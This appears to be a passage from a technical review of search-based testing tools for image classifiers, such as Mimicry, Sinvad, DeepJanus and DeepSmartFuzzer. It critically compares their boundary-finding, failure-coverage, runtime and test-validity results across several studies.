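Mimicry, Sinvad and DeepJanus all search for images near a classifier's decision boundary, but they alter images in different ways. DeepJanus redraws the curves in an image, which works for digits and simple pictures of clothing but not for photographs. Sinvad compresses images to latent coordinates with a variational autoencoder, then mixes the coordinates of different images and adds random noise. Mimicry uses StyleGAN, an image generator whose latent coordinates come in layers. The first layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture, and the last ones colour.

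To test around a 5, Mimicry generates a 5, checks which other class the classifier considers most probable (say, 6) and generates a 6. It then blends the two, layer by layer:

new layer = κ · (layer of the 5) + (1 − κ) · (layer of the 6).

Mimicry searches for a value of κ for each layer that brings the two probabilities close together. If another class becomes the strongest competitor during the search, Mimicry switches to that class.

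### Mimicry against Sinvad and DeepJanus

Weissl and colleagues compared the tools on MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10 photographs and ten classes from ImageNet. Each tool searched for 10 boundary images per class, running the classifier up to 15,000 times for each image. About 20 people per dataset then judged ten images from each tool.

In the table, the escape ratio is the share of images whose original class is no longer among the classifier's two most probable classes. A high ratio means many images ended up near a boundary between two other classes. The times are for 15,000 iterations. An image is valid if a judge recognised any of the collection's classes in it.

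| Images | Tool | Escape ratio | Time | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0 | 79.0 s | 96.5% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 0.01 | 3.3 s | 79.0% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 0.02 | 3.9 s | 83.0% |
| FashionMNIST | Mimicry | 0 | 76.6 s | 94.4% |
| FashionMNIST | Sinvad | 0.05 | 3.4 s | 75.7% |
| FashionMNIST | DeepJanus | 0.13 | 7.9 s | 81.6% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 0.01 | 78.0 s | 86.5% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 0.23 | 3.5 s | 67.3% |
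| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0.28 | 105.3 s | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 0 | 81.0 s | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sinvad | 0.30 | 4.9 s | 58.9% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 0.07 | 412.6 s | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 0.59 | 7.8 s | 70.7% |

Mimicry also had significantly smaller boundary distances in seven of eight comparisons, all but the one with Sinvad on MNIST, but its search minimises almost the same quantity. Its low escape ratio also follows partly from how it searches, because when the classifier gives the original class and its strongest competitor equal probabilities, the original class is always in the top two.

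### Measures that change the order

Label coverage describes how evenly a tool's boundary images are spread over the possible target classes, with 1 meaning perfectly even. Weissl and colleagues conclude that Mimicry significantly outperforms the other tools on this measure, but its lead is significant in only three of their eight comparisons. In three others (against both tools on MNIST and against Sinvad on FashionMNIST), the one-sided p-values are between 0.986 and 0.998, so a test in the opposite direction would have favoured the competitor.

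Weissl and colleagues point out that a high score isn't always desirable. A handwritten 7 can plausibly turn into a 1, but a boundary between 7 and 8 makes less sense, and random noise might produce it anyway.

Another weakness of the formula is that its result depends on the order of the classes, because it uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose every test made from a 5 has the same target. The distance from an even spread is 0.89 if that target is 0, the first of the nine other digits, but only 0.44 if it is 4, the middle one, although both suites have just one target.

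Weissl and colleagues also subtract each starting image from the final one, apply a filter that responds to sharp edges, and measure how much the result varies. Adding a new stroke therefore scores high, while blurring the image scores low. DeepJanus scored highest wherever it could run, which Weissl and colleagues attribute to the hard black-and-white edges in its images. The measure scores one image at a time, so it doesn't capture spread, and a hundred copies of the same heavily altered image would score as well as a hundred different ones.

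Sinvad ran 16 to 53 times as fast as Mimicry. In the 79 seconds Mimicry needs for one MNIST image, Sinvad could produce about 24, of which 19 would be valid at its usual rate. These times exclude training the image generators, which Weissl and colleagues had to do themselves for three of the datasets. If people have to label every image, Mimicry looks better, with 1.04 labels per valid image compared with 1.27 for Sinvad.

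The budgets were also less equal than they look. When Sinvad stops improving, it makes smaller and smaller changes and eventually stops. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it stopped at the earliest point it could, so its poor results there come partly from using less of its budget. DeepJanus, by contrast, averaged 105 seconds on house numbers with a standard deviation of 258, which suggests that a few very slow searches account for much of the total time.

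### Distance from the known failures

None of these measures shows how much of the failing part of the input space a tool has found. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, propose Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) for this. It is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest failure that the tool found:

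CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) · Σ_{z∈Z} min_{x∈A} ‖z − x‖.

Here Z is the set of known failures and A is the set the tool found. A lower value is better. To get Z, Sorokin and colleagues run the system on a grid of inputs and keep those that cause failures.

For example, suppose the input space is the line from 0 to 1 and the known failures are at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. One tool finds a hundred failures, including the first three, but none above 0.3. Its CID is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6)/6 = 0.25. Another tool finds only two failures, at 0.2 and 0.8, but there is one in each failing region, so its CID is lower, at 0.07.

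CID resembles dispersion, but it averages the distances instead of taking the largest and ignores the parts of the space where nothing fails. Finding another failure can lower CID but never raise it, so a tool that runs longer has an advantage. Sorokin and colleagues describe CID as unaffected by the number of failures found, which is true only in the sense that the formula divides by the number of known failures.

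CID's biggest limitation is that the tester has to map the failures before measuring how well a tool finds them. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend it for developing search methods on small problems, not for judging whether a new system has been tested enough.

### Why the best scores gather in few places

Sorokin and colleagues argue that searching for the best scores is poorly suited to covering a failing region. For example, suppose every class 0 prediction by the two-input classifier is a failure and the search tries to lower the probability of class 1. That probability is lowest at the corner (3, −10), 35 units below the curve. The failing region has an area of 48, but a search that finds the minimum will end at that single point.

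Many tools have several fitness functions and use Pareto optimisation, which looks for inputs that no other input dominates. With two fitness functions, the scores of these inputs usually form a curve, called the Pareto front, while the scores of failing inputs fill an area. With m fitness functions, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions, so it can't fill an m-dimensional failing region. In the input space, too, the undominated inputs usually form a thin slice of the failing region.

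Poor coverage is likely under this argument but not guaranteed. The argument applies only to where the search ends, and a tester can keep every failure found on the way there. It also holds only if the scores distinguish between inputs. If a whole region of inputs shares the best possible scores, none of them dominates another and the search doesn't favour any part of the region.

### Random search covers the failures better

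Sorokin and colleagues tested the prediction with two Pareto methods. NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm, and OMOPSO moves a swarm of candidates towards the best ones found so far. They also ran a version of NSGA-II with two features from DeepJanus: its fitness function rewards distance from earlier finds, and it regularly replaces weak candidates with random ones. The baseline was random search. They counted every failure each method found during the run, not just those in the final generation.

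One system was an automated parking system, not a classifier. In the simulator, a pedestrian steps into the car's path from behind an obstacle, and a test fails if the car is too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast. The system has only three inputs (the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the time the pedestrian starts walking), so it was feasible to map its failures with a grid of simulations. The grid had 25 values per input, or 15,625 simulations, and 558 failed under the loosest of three definitions of failure. Each method then had 2,000 simulations per run.

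The CID values in the table are averages over ten runs. The number of failures comes from one run with the loosest definition.

| Method | CID, loosest definition | CID, middle | CID, strictest | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.073 | 0.171 | 0.272 | 89 |
| OMOPSO | 0.106 | 0.326 | 0.451 | 57 |
| NSGA-II with added diversity | 0.153 | 0.243 | 0.313 | 137 |
| NSGA-II | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.438 | 429 |

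NSGA-II found nearly five times as many failures as random search, so it would rank first on the number of failures alone. But its failures were close together, which made its CID three times as high as random search's.

The second system was a digit classifier. The searches altered 20 pictures of a 5, with 1,000 tests per run, and used the DeepJanus score and the brightness of the stroke as fitness functions. Random search had a lower CID than NSGA-II or OMOPSO in about 98% of pairings, and a lower CID than the more diverse NSGA-II in over 90%. Across both systems, the added diversity closed about half the gap between NSGA-II and random search.

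These results are convincing for the two systems, but both tests suit random search. The known failures come from an even grid, and random tests are also spread evenly. Failures were common too, at 18% to 27% of the grid for digits. If only one input in a million failed, 1,000 random tests would almost certainly find no failures, and there would be no CID to compute. In the parking system, only 0.4% of the grid failed under the strictest definition, and random search's lead over NSGA-II was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08).

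NSGA-II also found a first failure sooner. Under the loosest definition of failure, it took 1.5 iterations on average, compared with 5 for random search. However, its first generation has 40 inputs spread across the space, and 40 random inputs would include a failure about 77% of the time. Much of this early success therefore comes from the initial inputs rather than from evolution. An iteration may also contain a different number of tests for each method.

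### A guided search that found the worst conditions

Guided search did much better than random search in a study by Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*. They tested a classifier that decides whether a picture contains a dog. Five attributes describe each picture: weather, place, time of day, the dog's colour and viewpoint. After they removed impossible combinations of these attributes, such as snow inside a house, 1,032 were left.

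A text-to-image generator made 50 pictures for each combination, which took about 200 hours on one graphics card. Le Coz and colleagues recorded the classifier's accuracy on every combination. They could then replay different methods of choosing what to test next and count how many of the 103 worst combinations each had found.

Bayesian optimisation fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Here, a simple linear model predicted accuracy from the attributes. Bayesian optimisation found all 103 after about 300 tests according to one passage in the paper, or about 410 according to another. That is roughly 60 to 80 hours of computing. Choosing at random would take 1,023 tests on average, or nearly the full 200 hours. A genetic algorithm came second. Combinatorial testing, which Input Distribution Coverage uses, was not much better than random choice.

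Two features of this task probably explain why guidance worked. The method removed each combination from the list after testing it, so the search could not keep returning to the same failures. A linear model could also predict accuracy from the attributes. Le Coz and colleagues warn that such a search could miss a combination that is difficult for some unrelated reason, much as a search that follows the probability misses the faulty disc in the two-input classifier.

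This study comes close to reporting exploration and runtime together, but it measures accuracy rather than changes in probability. Weissl and colleagues report probabilities and runtime but not explored volume, and Sorokin and colleagues report coverage of the failures but don't time the searches. None of the three studies shows how probability change, explored volume and runtime trade off for the same tool.

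### Counting misclassified images

In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) compare two search methods by how many misclassified images they produce. Both search an image generator's latent space, which has 100 dimensions for MNIST digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 photographs. The evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates a population of candidates. Multistart local search makes random changes to a single candidate and restarts elsewhere after 1,000 evaluations without improvement.

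| Images | Evolutionary algorithm | Multistart local search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 523,273 | 410,017 | 28% more |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,990,348 | 2,193,465 | 36% more |

The two methods had the same number of evaluations, and the evolutionary algorithm led in all 20 classes. (Nesmachnow and Toutouh give the differences as 22% and 27% because they divide by the larger number.) Its lead ranged from 9% for the digit 1 to 159% for the digit 6.

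The counts include every misclassified image generated during a search. A population that settles around one weakness can produce thousands of similar images, while a local search that restarts has to find a new weakness each time. The evolutionary algorithm could therefore have the highest count and still do worse on CID, as NSGA-II did in the parking system. Nesmachnow and Toutouh don't report the spread of the images or the runtime, so the experiment shows only which method produces more misclassified images per evaluation.

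### Judging fuzzers by the coverage they gain

Earlier comparisons often used neuron coverage criteria as the goal. DeepSmartFuzzer (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) divides an image into nine regions and changes the brightness, contrast or blur of one region at a time. It chooses the changes with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of changes and returns more often to those that have raised coverage.

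Demir and colleagues compared it with DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, which make random changes to the whole image. DeepHunter's code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version. Each tool was supposed to produce about 1,000 inputs that raised coverage, but some ran out of time. The table gives the average gain in percentage points on LeNet-5, a digit classifier, with the number of inputs in brackets.

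| Criterion | DeepSmartFuzzer | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 2.16 (363) | 0.51 (86) | 0.13 (0.3) |
| Multisection coverage | 1.99 (1,024) | 1.77 (1,051) | 0.75 (448) |
| Boundary coverage | 7.82 (1,024) | 6.23 (1,021) | 0.13 (0.7) |
| Strong activation coverage | 9.03 (725) | 8.40 (1,022) | 0 (0) |

DeepSmartFuzzer has the highest gain in every row, but the numbers of inputs differ too much to rank the tools by gain alone. On neuron coverage, it gained four times as much as DeepHunter in the same two hours. Both tools gained about 0.6 points per hundred inputs, so DeepSmartFuzzer's advantage came from finding useful inputs faster. On another network, LeNet-4, DeepHunter gained more boundary coverage than DeepSmartFuzzer, 13.2 points compared with 11.5.

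TensorFuzz did badly partly because it generates inputs one at a time, and Demir and colleagues did not extend its time limit as they did for the other tools. They ran each experiment only three times, so the small differences in strong activation coverage could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't show that higher coverage exposed more mistakes. Between 6% and 18% of DeepSmartFuzzer's inputs caused errors on LeNet-1, depending on the criterion, but Demir and colleagues don't report this figure for the other two tools.

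### Only valid tests should count

A changed prediction is a failure only if the image still shows its original class, so the number of real failures is

real failures = failures reported × share of them that still show the original class.

The share of images that have kept their original class should come from people's judgements of the failing images. The share for all generated images would probably be too high, because images that have turned into another class are more likely to be among the reported failures.

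The next table gives the judges' answers in Weissl and colleagues' study. The first figure in each cell is how often they saw the original class, and the second is how often they saw either the original or the target class.

| Images | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46%, 88% | 36%, 63% | 69%, 78% |
| FashionMNIST | 42%, 70% | 27%, 48% | 27%, 47% |
| SVHN | 24%, 57% | 13%, 37% | 33%, 41% |
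| CIFAR-10 | 47%, 56% | 26%, 38% | Not run |
| ImageNet | 19%, 25% | 24%, 31% | Not run |

DeepJanus is the best of the three at preserving the original digit, which a tester looking for mistakes needs. Mimicry is better at producing images that show one of the two intended classes. This matters more to a tester studying the boundary, who may want images that people read as either class.

In Riccio and Tonella's study, only 9% of Sinvad's valid house numbers still showed the original digit. Weissl and colleagues' results imply a figure of about 20%. The searches and samples differ, but in both studies most valid house numbers had changed label.

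Validity can also favour a tool that changes very little. On ImageNet, Sinvad mostly blurs the starting photograph, so people can often still recognise the animal, while Mimicry blends two animals into something less familiar. A tool that returned every image unchanged would score very well on validity without exploring anything, so validity is better used as a requirement for tests than as a score to maximise. With only ten images per tool and collection, small differences in these percentages mean little.

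The other studies rely on weaker checks. Sorokin and colleagues limited how far a digit could change but did not ask people to judge the results. About a quarter of the altered 5s on their grid failed, and some of those may no longer look like a 5. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could classify all their images correctly but describe no experiment with human judges. With the more productive of their two fitness functions, the classifier labelled 59% of the misclassified 3s as "9", but the generator may really have drawn a 9 in some of those images.

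Le Coz and colleagues filtered their pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They kept a picture only if it matched its own description better than any of the other 1,031 descriptions, and sometimes had to generate hundreds of pictures to get 50. The filter still let through cartoons, which made up nearly all the pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night. Low accuracy on such a combination may be due to the drawing style rather than the weather.

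For measures of spread, testers have to remove the invalid images and recalculate the score, because reducing the original score by the percentage of invalid images isn't enough. Suppose one suite has tests at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1 on a line, covering a range of 0.8, and another has tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, covering a range of 0.6. If the test at 1 in the first suite and the test at 0.4 in the second are invalid, both suites are 80% valid, but the first suite's range falls to 0.3 while the second's stays at 0.6.
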